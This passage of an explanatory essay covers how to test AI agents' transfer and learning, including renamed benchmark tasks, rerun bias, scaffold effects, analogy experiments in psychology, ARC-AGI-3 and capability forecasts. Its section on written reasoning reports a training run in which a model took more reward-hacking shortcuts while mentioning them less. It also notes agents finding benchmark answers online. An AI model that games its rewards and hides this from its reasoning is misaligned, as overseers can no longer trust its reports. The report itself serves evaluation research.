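Removing tools from the shop lowered every model's score, by between 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.32 for GPT-5, compared with the version just before the removal. Li and colleagues instead compare every version with the original shop, and on that measure removing tools hurt every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version just before the removal is the better baseline because it already includes the two earlier changes to the shop. GPT-5 also made more tool calls after the removal (20.6 per task, up from 14.9), which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use tools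 that no longer worked.

Even the better baseline can't isolate the effect of an edit, because the customers' requests changed too. The program wrote new requests for each version, based on the tools in that version, and the new requests may have been easier or harder. A cleaner test would use only requests that an agent can fulfil in all four versions.

The scores in the table also don't measure how well agents cope with change, since the agents had no experience of the earlier shop. Li and colleagues tested that separately by giving agents records of their own work in a previous version of the shop. Most models then made fewer tool calls but did no better. Some did worse, which is negative transfer from out-of-date experience.

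### Renamed security challenges

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Security competitions test it with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver examines a program to find a hidden string of text called the flag. Many solutions are online, so a model may have seen them in training. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 27 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 61 from NYU-CTF, a harder collection.

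In a test for recall, models received only the description of each challenge, without the program, and had to give the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%), which is very unlikely unless it had seen them before. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each matched at least four consecutive characters in 25.9% of the flags. This is weaker evidence of recall, because flags often contain readable words that a model might guess. On NYU-CTF, no model produced a complete flag, and at most 3.3% of answers matched in part.

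Benkraouda and colleagues then took the challenges that each of three models had solved, changed their names or paraphrased their descriptions, and ran the agents again. The table shows the share of these challenges that each model solved again.

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
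| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

The changes had little effect on picoCTF but lowered GPT-5's score on NYU-CTF by up to 30 points. If models had used the names to retrieve stored solutions, renaming should have done more harm on picoCTF, where they had memorised some flags. Benkraouda and colleagues attribute the drops to reliance on surface cues, but the scoring method could produce the same pattern even if the models ignored the names.

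### The rerun trap

An agent that always solves 50 of 100 tasks and solves each of the other 50 half the time will solve about 75 on its first run. Suppose a tester keeps those 75 and runs the agent on them again without changing anything. The agent will solve the 50 reliable tasks and about half of the other 25, for an average total of 62.5. That is 83% of the 75, so the agent seems to have lost 17 points. If the tester had also renamed the tasks, they would have wrongly attributed this drop to the renaming.

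The drop appears because the tester kept the tasks on which the agent had been lucky and discarded those on which it had been unlucky. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the share of its first successes that it should repeat is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

This equals 100% only if the agent solves every task either always or never.

The three models solved 82% to 93% of the picoCTF challenges at the first attempt but only 28% to 48% of those in NYU-CTF, so more of their NYU-CTF successes were probably lucky. GPT-5's 30-point drop appears to be six challenges out of 20. If it had a 70% chance of solving each of those 20, it would fail six on average in a rerun with the original names. Benkraouda and colleagues made only one attempt at each version, so their results don't show how much of the drop the renaming caused.

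A tester who reruns only the failures faces the reverse problem and will see some improvement whatever they change. Benkraouda and colleagues gave failed agents more money to spend, more rounds of planning or instructions to persist, and the agents then solved 10% to 15% of the challenges they had failed. Some of those successes were probably luck, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that the agents mostly lacked ability rather than resources.

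The remedy is to run the agent repeatedly on both the original and the altered version of every task, including those it failed at first. Mahmud and colleagues did this. If $r_0(i)$ is the pass rate on the original of task $i$ and $r_p(i)$ the pass rate on its variants, the average drop over $n$ tasks is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_0(i) - r_p(i)\big).$$

In the imaginary example, the agent would average 75% on both versions, so the expected drop would be zero. A single run of each version would remove the bias, but chance could still produce an apparent change of up to about 10 points in either direction. With 20 runs of each, that margin would shrink to about two points.

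It is also better to make a new variant for every run than to repeat a few variants. Suppose the tester can afford $R$ runs on altered versions of a task and makes $K$ runs on each variant. Mahmud and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated pass rate is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the variants differ in difficulty and $\nu$ how much luck affects a run on any one of them. If the variants differ at all, the variance is smallest when $K = 1$.

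The tester should also run both versions during the same period. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace the model behind a service without telling users.

### Skill, scaffold, tools and budget

A drop in score that persists across repeated runs may still have a cause other than a lack of skill. In the tests by Mahmud and colleagues, altering the code of the SWE-bench Verified tasks lowered Qwen 3.6-27B's score by 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent but 5.5 in OpenCode. MiniMax M2.5 showed the opposite pattern, losing 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. Each model had the same weights in both scaffolds, so its stored knowledge can't explain the difference. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and tasks. Testing Qwen only in OpenCode would have made it look fragile.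 With drops this small, though, chance probably explains some of the reversals too.

Scaffolds also affect performance on unaltered tasks. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On one set of web tasks, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. A tester should therefore run the original and altered tasks in at least two scaffolds. If the alteration lowers the score in only one, that scaffold is probably part of the cause.

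Unreliable tools can also make an agent look less skilled. Kapoor and colleagues found that on two benchmarks, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. Across three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, but an alteration that makes them more common could lower a competent agent's score. A tester can check for this by running a script that performs a known correct sequence of actions in the altered environment. If the script sometimes fails, the environment is at fault.

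It is harder to tell from the way a run ends whether a larger budget would have helped. Half of the failed runs in the reverse-engineering study ended when the agent had spent its allowance, but most of these agents had not been close to a solution. When Benkraouda and colleagues raised the allowance from $3 to $5, Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 14% of the challenges on which it had previously run out of budget.

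The 100-step limit may have mattered more on the double-click websites than on the unaltered ones. Rerunning both with a 200-step limit would show whether it did. If the performance gap narrowed, that would mean the agents could adapt but needed more steps. Raising the limit only on the altered sites would be an unfair test, because extra steps might also help on the unaltered ones.

An agent can also succeed for the wrong reason. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents came across a benchmark's answers online, and one scaffold, meant to show the agent a few worked examples, that included some of the test tasks. They found both problems by examining records of what the agents had read and done, because neither was visible in the scores.

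### Written reasoning as evidence

Those records usually include the agent's written reasoning, which can sometimes help show whether it remembered a solution or worked it out. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it was drawing on its memory of Django. But the absence of any mention of a remembered solution is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

A training accident at Google shows how far a model's written reasoning can diverge from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, also affected this reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts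 became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

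This was one small run on a model that Google did not release, and it concerned shortcuts rather than memory. But a model that has learned not to mention shortcuts might also leave out that it has seen a task before. Even before the penalty took effect, about one shortcut in nine was missing from the reasoning.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for the ability existed yet.

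A tester can still use an agent's written reasoning as a source of hypotheses to check by altering the task. Suppose a coding agent writes that an error message in the bug report led it to the faulty file. The tester can remove the message and run the agent 20 times on each version of the report. If the agent goes straight to the same file just as often without the message, something else probably guided it, perhaps its memory of the project.

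## Hints, examples and learning during the task

Testers can learn about an agent by giving it help as well as by changing its task. If an agent fails a task but succeeds when told that an earlier task is relevant, it had the knowledge it needed but had not noticed that the knowledge applied. Psychologists used a medical puzzle and a military story to separate having knowledge from noticing that it applies in human subjects.

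### The fortress and the tumour

In a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students a story with a parallel solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads to it. The general sends small groups down all the roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. The table combines results from three of the experiments.

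| What the students had | Found the solution, at least in part |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint that it might help | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, and a hint that one might help | 92% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 20% |
| One memorised story, no hint | 43% |
| The same students with one story, after a hint | 76% |

The students who memorised three stories thought they were taking a memory test. Those who got the hint and those who didn't recalled the fortress story about equally well (32 and 34 of its 43 statements), so forgetting can't explain the gap between 92% and 20%. The experiment had only 27 students, but later studies found the same pattern. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that better performance with a hint means retrieving the earlier problem is a part of transfer people find hard unaided.

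Holyoak and Koh give typical rates of 10% with no story, 30% with the story but no hint, and 75% with both. From these one can estimate how many of the people who could use the story noticed it by themselves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{story}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{hint}} - p_{\text{none}}} = \frac{30 - 10}{75 - 10} \approx 31\%.$$

A test without hints would therefore miss about two thirds of the people who could transfer the solution.

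The story also narrowed the range of students' ideas. Among those who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who read about the fortress. This narrowing could do harm, but only when the example doesn't fit the problem.

### Comparing two stories

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, proposed that people notice an analogy more easily once they have drawn a general scheme from concrete cases. They had students read a second story, in which firefighters surround a blaze and all throw water at once, and describe what the two stories had in common. These students solved the tumour problem more often, whether or not they received a hint.

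In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested whether the benefit came from comparing the two stories or just from reading an extra one. Each group had only 19 students. Before any hint, nine of those who compared the stories (47%) found the solution, against three of those who read both without comparing them (16%).

The benefit was also fragile. When students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem, only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved the problem unprompted, about the rate expected with no story. A hint raised this to 71%, so most still had the knowledge. Unprompted transfer still occurred after a week's delay when students had read three stories, answered detailed questions about the solution, and received a version of the tumour problem reworded to emphasise a feature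 it shared with the stories.

### Did they know the story well enough?

In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander object to this whole type of experiment because participants have known the source story for perhaps twenty minutes. In ordinary life, people draw analogies from things they have known for years, as when an economist sees supply and demand in an unusual situation. They argue that the experiments show only that people who learn something superficially make superficial analogies to it.

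One of Holyoak and Koh's experiments fits this objection. Some psychology students had studied the tumour problem in their textbook and discussed it in class. Three to seven days later, they got a problem about using lasers to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb, with no mention of the earlier lesson. Of these students, 81% solved it, compared with 10% of students whose textbook left out the tumour problem. Three of the four who failed could not solve the tumour problem either, so they may never have learned it.

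However, lasers are much more like rays than soldiers are, and Holyoak and Koh think this similarity is the most likely reason for the high rate. The experiment changed both how well students knew the source and how similar the problems looked, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

Researchers could test the two explanations with a language model. They could fine-tune one copy on hundreds of tasks that need a particular method, put a single example in another copy's prompt, and then give both the same disguised problem without a hint. If the first copy used the method much more often, that would support Hofstadter and Sander's explanation, at least for models. The tumour problem itself would be useless for this test, because the models' training data probably includes many accounts of it.

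### Four ways to run an agent

The same logic can be used to test agents. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks under four conditions: with no help, with a general hint that something it already knows may help, with a solved example that needs the same method, and with an unrelated solved example of equal length. The unrelated example works like an active control group, because it shows the agent what a good answer looks like but not how to solve the problem. The related examples could come from Zhang and colleagues' seed problems and their variants at several distances.

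| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeds alone | It had the method and applied it, which shows nothing about learning during the task |
| The general hint helps as much as the related example | It had the method but did not apply it |
| Only the related example helps | It learned the method from the example, or the hint was too vague a reminder |
| Both examples help equally | They showed the expected format or prompted more careful work |
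| The related example helps on matching problems but hurts on look-alikes | It copies the method without checking that it fits |
| Nothing helps | It lacks something the example doesn't supply, or the tools or budget are at fault |

If only the related example helps, the tester can try hints that are more specific than the vague hint but less complete than the example. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes this as graduated prompting, in which the teacher records how many prompts a learner needs and how specific they have to be. An agent that succeeds when told the name of a method must already have known the method.

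Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a comparison in *OpenSkill*, using SkillsBench, a set of agent tasks from 11 fields. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 25.5% of the tasks with no notes, 23.9% with notes it wrote beforehand from its own knowledge, and 44.5% with notes written by people. Writing its own notes should have helped Opus if it knew the methods and had merely failed to think of them. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 32.2% with its own notes, and reached 44.8% with the human ones. It therefore seems to have had some useful knowledge that it did not apply unprompted, although both models mostly lacked the knowledge they needed. Testing unrelated notes of the same length would have shown how much of the gain came from simply having instructions to follow.

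### Tests that allow learning

In 1999, Bransford and Schwartz argued for dynamic assessment that goes further than giving hints. They called the usual transfer test "sequestered problem solving" because the learner works alone, like a jury kept away from outside information. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up, ask questions and try again. A test on the first day of a physics course may find no transfer from calculus, even if students who have studied calculus go on to learn the physics much faster than the others. Savings measure this effect, but Bransford and Schwartz also wanted to know what kind of earlier learning prepares people to learn.

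The National Research Council describes an experiment in which one group of college students summarised a text on a theory of memory and then heard a lecture. A second group compared simplified data from memory experiments before hearing the same lecture. A third spent twice as long on the data but had no lecture. The second group did much better than the other two at predicting the results of a new memory study. Working with the data had made the lecture more useful, but a test given before the lecture could easily have failed to show this benefit.

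Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin turned this idea into a full design in 2004. In their statistics lessons, some ninth-grade students tried to invent their own method of comparing scores from different scales, while others were shown a standard method and practised it. On a later test, half of each group found a worked example among the questions, and everyone had to solve a related problem later in the test. The worked example helped the students who had tried to invent a method much more than those who had practised the standard one. Without it, the two ways of teaching gave similar results. The design is called double transfer because students have to apply something from the lesson when they study the example, then apply what they learn from it to the final problem.

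For an agent, the worked example could be the manual for an unfamiliar tool. The tester takes a trained copy of a model, $T$, and a control copy, $C$, and tests each with and without the manual. The extra benefit that the trained copy gets from the manual is

$$(T_{\text{manual}} - T_{\text{none}}) - (C_{\text{manual}} - C_{\text{none}}).$$

Suppose a trained copy of an agent and a control copy both solve 20% of tasks without a manual. With the manual, the trained copy solves 60% and the control solves 35%, so training increased the benefit of the manual by 25 percentage points. A test without the manual would have measured zero transfer. As in other training studies, the control copy needs an equal amount of training on something else.

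### Notes that an agent writes for itself

When an agent keeps notes on earlier tasks, a search program usually picks which notes the agent sees, so the scaffold does part of the model's work of noticing which ones are relevant. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, the program compared the wording of the current task with a short description of each note and gave the agent the five closest matches. Each note came from a whole task or a subtask, and contained either written instructions or code.

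Across three benchmarks and 11 models, notes on whole tasks lowered average success by 1.2 percentage points when written as text and 4.1 when written as code. Notes on subtasks raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. These changes are relative to the same agent without notes, which matters because the agent that split tasks into parts was often better to begin with. The agent that worked on whole tasks also did better with the subtask notes than with its own on every benchmark, so the advantage came at least partly from the notes.

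The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows success rates on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests across nine simulated apps.

| Model | Whole tasks: no notes, text, code | Subtasks: no notes, text, code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.1%, 58.0%, 52.3% | 68.3%, 72.4%, 77.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.4%, 18.0%, 14.4% | 27.3%, 35.5%, 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.3%, 17.0%, 1.0% | 26.4%, 25.2%, 23.7% |

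Gemini, by far the strongest model on this benchmark, gained most from code notes on subtasks, so the overall advantage of text notes may not hold for stronger models. Qwen3-235B benefited even from whole-task notes. Several of the smaller models solved almost nothing with or without notes, which brings the average effects closer to zero.

A note on a whole task tends to include details specific to that task, and an agent that retrieves the note for a different task may follow them. The researchers scored each set of notes on how closely it matched real tasks and on how evenly its relevance was spread across tasks. The product of the two scores predicted success, but neither score did so alone. Similarly, the students who compared two stories needed a scheme that left out the soldiers and the firemen but kept the idea of converging from several sides.

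Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) got better results from code in *SkillCraft*, where agents could save a successful series of tool calls as a function and run it again on new inputs. GPT-5.2 solved 114 of 126 tasks with this option and 109 without it, a difference that could be chance. On tasks it solved both ways, the option cut its average token use by 79%. Functions saved at one level of difficulty also ran reliably at other levels and when other models used them.

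This easy-to-hard transfer is near transfer, since an easy task might ask for three facts about each of three software projects and a hard one for five facts about each of five. The benchmark was built around repeated steps, and the system checked each function before saving it, which may explain why code worked better here than in *Break It Down, Pass It On*. Functions that called other saved functions were less reliable, because errors in one spread to the rest. Even a function that runs without errors doesn't guarantee that the agent solves the task.

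### When the notes go out of date

An agent that learns from experience also has to notice when a lesson is no longer true. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* with ReScopeBench, a series of 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications. At 26 points, they changed an application without telling the agent. For example, if a delivery folder moved but the delivery policy stayed the same, the agent had to correct the folder's location in its notes and keep the policy.

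Each of 20 models did the tasks twice, once with its notes and history kept and once with both deleted after every task. The table shows average task scores out of 100. It also shows the share of necessary corrections that the notes contained after the first task affected by a change.

| Model | Notes deleted | Notes kept | Notes kept, first task after a change | Corrections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
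| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.2 | 74.1 | 39.4 | 28.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8 | 74.0 | 39.1 | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25.7 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 33.5% |

Keeping notes made a very large difference, partly because the experiment limited how much each agent could explore. An agent with no notes often couldn't rediscover everything within that limit. A higher limit would probably shrink the gap between agents with and without notes.

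No model recorded more than 37.63% of the corrections straight away, though the stronger ones caught up over later tasks. Scores also fell sharply on the first task after a change. It is unclear whether outdated notes were still better than none, because the score of 39 with outdated notes comes from 26 tasks, while the score of 25 without notes is an average over all the tasks. A fair comparison needs the scores without notes on the same 26 tasks. The agents also sometimes failed a request even though their notes contained everything necessary. Many of Gick and Holyoak's students similarly failed to apply a story they remembered fairly well.

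### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests learning during a task more directly. The agent plays short visual games on a 64 by 64 grid without instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private games for a competition.

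Earlier versions of the test used static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the new format was meant to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn, by counting the actions they take to explore and to carry out a plan. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the count also includes restarts of a level, so an agent can't experiment and then start again without adding to its count.

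The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score. If a typical good first-time human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

or zero if it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. An agent that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 gets 25%. One that takes 200 gets 1%.

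Frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. Because of the squaring, an agent could get such a score by never finishing a level or by finishing them all with more than ten times as many actions as a person. The penalty is useful because without it an agent could pass by trying nearly everything. But a tester who wants to know what went wrong should also look at the share of levels completed.

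Scores then rose quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the model on the semi-private games with the organisers' standard scaffold. EconoTimes (2026) gives 99.9% for the same model with a "provider adapter". Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with such an adapter, and the winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where programs must run offline, scored 72.56%.

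### Disputes over the scaffold and the score

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from the set-up, since the model was the same. OpenAI had already objected to the official scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its own version kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses old material when the prompt gets too long. These two settings tripled GPT-5.6's score. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

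OpenAI's objection is strong. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test of learning that withholds a model's recent reasoning from it partly measures the effect of losing memory. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and a common set-up makes it easier to compare models. But an agent's score with its normal memory is more relevant for forecasting what it can learn once deployed.

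Scaffolds can also do some of the learning. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. This result is for the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the model, the software around it and the engineers who designed that software each contributed. If engineers build advice about grid games into a scaffold, they have done part of the exploring in advance. Testing the same scaffold on an unfamiliar kind of task, such as using an undocumented office program, would show how general it is.

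The visual format may have held models back too. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level and people needed 47, so the human advantage disappeared. Text suits models better than people, and some of the spatial puzzles did not translate exactly. But the result suggests some of the early failures came from difficulty reading the grid, as with the mathematics problems written up and down a page.

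The human baseline is hard to interpret because first-time players of these games have usually played others. They may try walking into a coloured square because that worked in an earlier game, which is transfer rather than learning from scratch. Models can gain the same advantage if developers train them on similar games, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise in scores came from such training.

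Testers can measure learning within a game, whatever the agent knew beforehand, by running it on every level twice, once with its memory of earlier levels and once with that memory deleted. If it needs 30 actions on the fifth level with its memory and 90 without, the first four levels saved it 60 actions. If it needs 30 in both runs, it either recognised the game at once or worked out the rules again in very few actions, and a score of 100% would not distinguish between these two explanations.

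## What transfer implies for capability forecasts

A forecast of AI capability uses scores on existing tasks to predict success on other tasks, often by future models. It therefore depends on an assumption about transfer, even if the forecaster never states it. The table lists the assumptions behind common kinds of forecast.

| Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The trend on one benchmark continues | Developers' methods will keep working on this kind of task |
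| The trend in task length continues | What helps models finish longer software tasks will work on still longer ones, and perhaps outside software |
| A general capability index keeps rising | Scores that rose together in the past will go on rising together |
| Benchmark gains will change people's jobs | Skill at checkable tasks carries over to work with unclear goals, colleagues and local knowledge |

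Forecasts that extend the trend on a single benchmark need the least transfer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty level within half a year. Extending that trend would have required no view about other games. But such a trend ends when models reach the benchmark's ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that score as the tier's ceiling.

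### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a scale with no such ceiling in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A simple curve for the chance of success is

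$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 40 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks and 95% of the time on tasks of about two hours.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models have a 50% horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Growing from one week to a working year of about 50 weeks takes 5.6 doublings, so the trend would reach year-long tasks after another 20 months, in the summer of 2028.

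That date is not very sensitive to errors in the human timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A large systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace this would move the date by only about four months either way.

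The assumptions about transfer are much shakier. A year-long project differs from 50 week-long tasks because its early decisions have consequences that only appear months later. Either skill at shorter tasks must carry over to such projects, or developers must find a way to train agents on the projects themselves. Many readers also extend the trend beyond software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people take a chart of software tasks as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

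METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of this problem. The new tasks include more open-ended ones, where success depends on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports these results and says the central question is how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

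### Horizons inside AI companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents in their own work. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate the horizon at which models should succeed 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. For September's best models, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure, implying an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

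A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled as fast as on METR's tasks, forecasts based on the chart would be about a year and a half early, a modest error for this kind of forecast. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October. But this evidence covers only a few months, and researchers may give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would make the horizon's growth look slower than it is.

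Some internal tasks may also be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%.

OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon at very roughly three hours. With $\beta$ equal to 1, the 80% horizon would be 45 minutes. An 80% horizon as short as 12 minutes suggests that many failures have little to do with length. The kind of task clearly matters, since agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

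### One index for many tests

A forecaster can try to cover more kinds of task by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this on a single scale. Such indexes usually rest on item response theory, which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a common version, the expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

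where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Each model has only one $C_m$, so anything that raises it raises the expected score on every test. A forecast of the index thus assumes that future gains will spread across tests as past gains did.

Gains already spread unevenly across subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On single-subject versions of the index, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. These differences are small, and a two-point gap may mean little, since Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 overall.

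The choice of fields in a benchmark can decide which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and trading. They left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although they call it bad at software engineering. It could have lost the lead if the benchmark had included more software tasks and fewer from other fields.

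An index's scale also limits what it can predict. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a higher score is evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. It also points out that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative and further gains matter less. A straight line on an index may therefore correspond to rapid or slow progress at useful work.

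### General gains and test-specific gains

The statistical model that separates a better memory from skill at one memory test in people can also make a forecaster's assumptions explicit. For a language model's gains on tests A and B, it gives

$$\Delta x_A = \lambda_A \, \Delta\eta + \Delta s_A, \qquad \Delta x_B = \lambda_B \, \Delta\eta + \Delta s_B,$$

where $\Delta\eta$ is the gain in general ability, each $\lambda$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and each $\Delta s$ is the gain specific to that test.

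Suppose a gain of 20 points on A has usually come with a gain of 10 on B, and that general ability produced both, so $\lambda_B$ is half of $\lambda_A$. If a new model gains 20 points on A, a forecaster who extends the old pattern will predict a gain of 10 on B. But if three quarters of the new gain is specific to A, perhaps because the developer bought thousands of practice tasks like those in A, only 5 of the 20 points reflect general ability. The expected gain on B is half of that, or 2.5 points.

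| Source of the new gain on A | Gain on A | Expected gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| General ability only | 20 | 10 |
| Three quarters specific to A | 20 | 2.5 |
| Three quarters specific to A, plus separate training on B worth 7.5 points | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, the old pattern holds and the forecast is correct, although only a quarter of the gain on B comes from general ability. The forecast will fail for a test C that depends on general ability as much as B does but that nobody trains for, because C will rise by only 2.5 points.

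The past ratio may mislead too. If half of B's earlier 10-point gains came from separate training on B, general ability contributed only 5 points for every 20 on A. The expected gain on B without further training on B is then 1.25 points. The example also treats points as equal units, which Lewis disputes, so it is more useful for finding hidden assumptions than for calculating a forecast.

### Why scores rise together

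Scores on different tests may correlate across models because skills transfer, so that training on mathematics also improves coding. They may also correlate because developers train on many subjects at once. A company with more money, data and computing power can improve its model at mathematics, coding and office work separately. All three scores will then be higher than a poorer company's, and a general factor would appear in the scores even if no skill transfers.

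The same problem arises with people, as the studies of memory training showed. With language models, researchers can test the cause directly by training identical copies on different material. The gain in software engineering after office training suggests that some skills carry over. Researchers can rarely run this test on commercial models, because each new model usually differs from the last in data, training methods and size at once.

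Scores in different subjects may have risen together because of transfer or because developers trained on each subject separately. The cause may not matter much to a forecaster for a subject that every major developer trains on, but it matters a great deal for work that developers have little reason to train on, such as the internal procedures of one hospital. If transfer raised the scores, models should improve at that work too, but if separate training did, the hospital could see little benefit from years of rising scores.

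### Predicting one field from another

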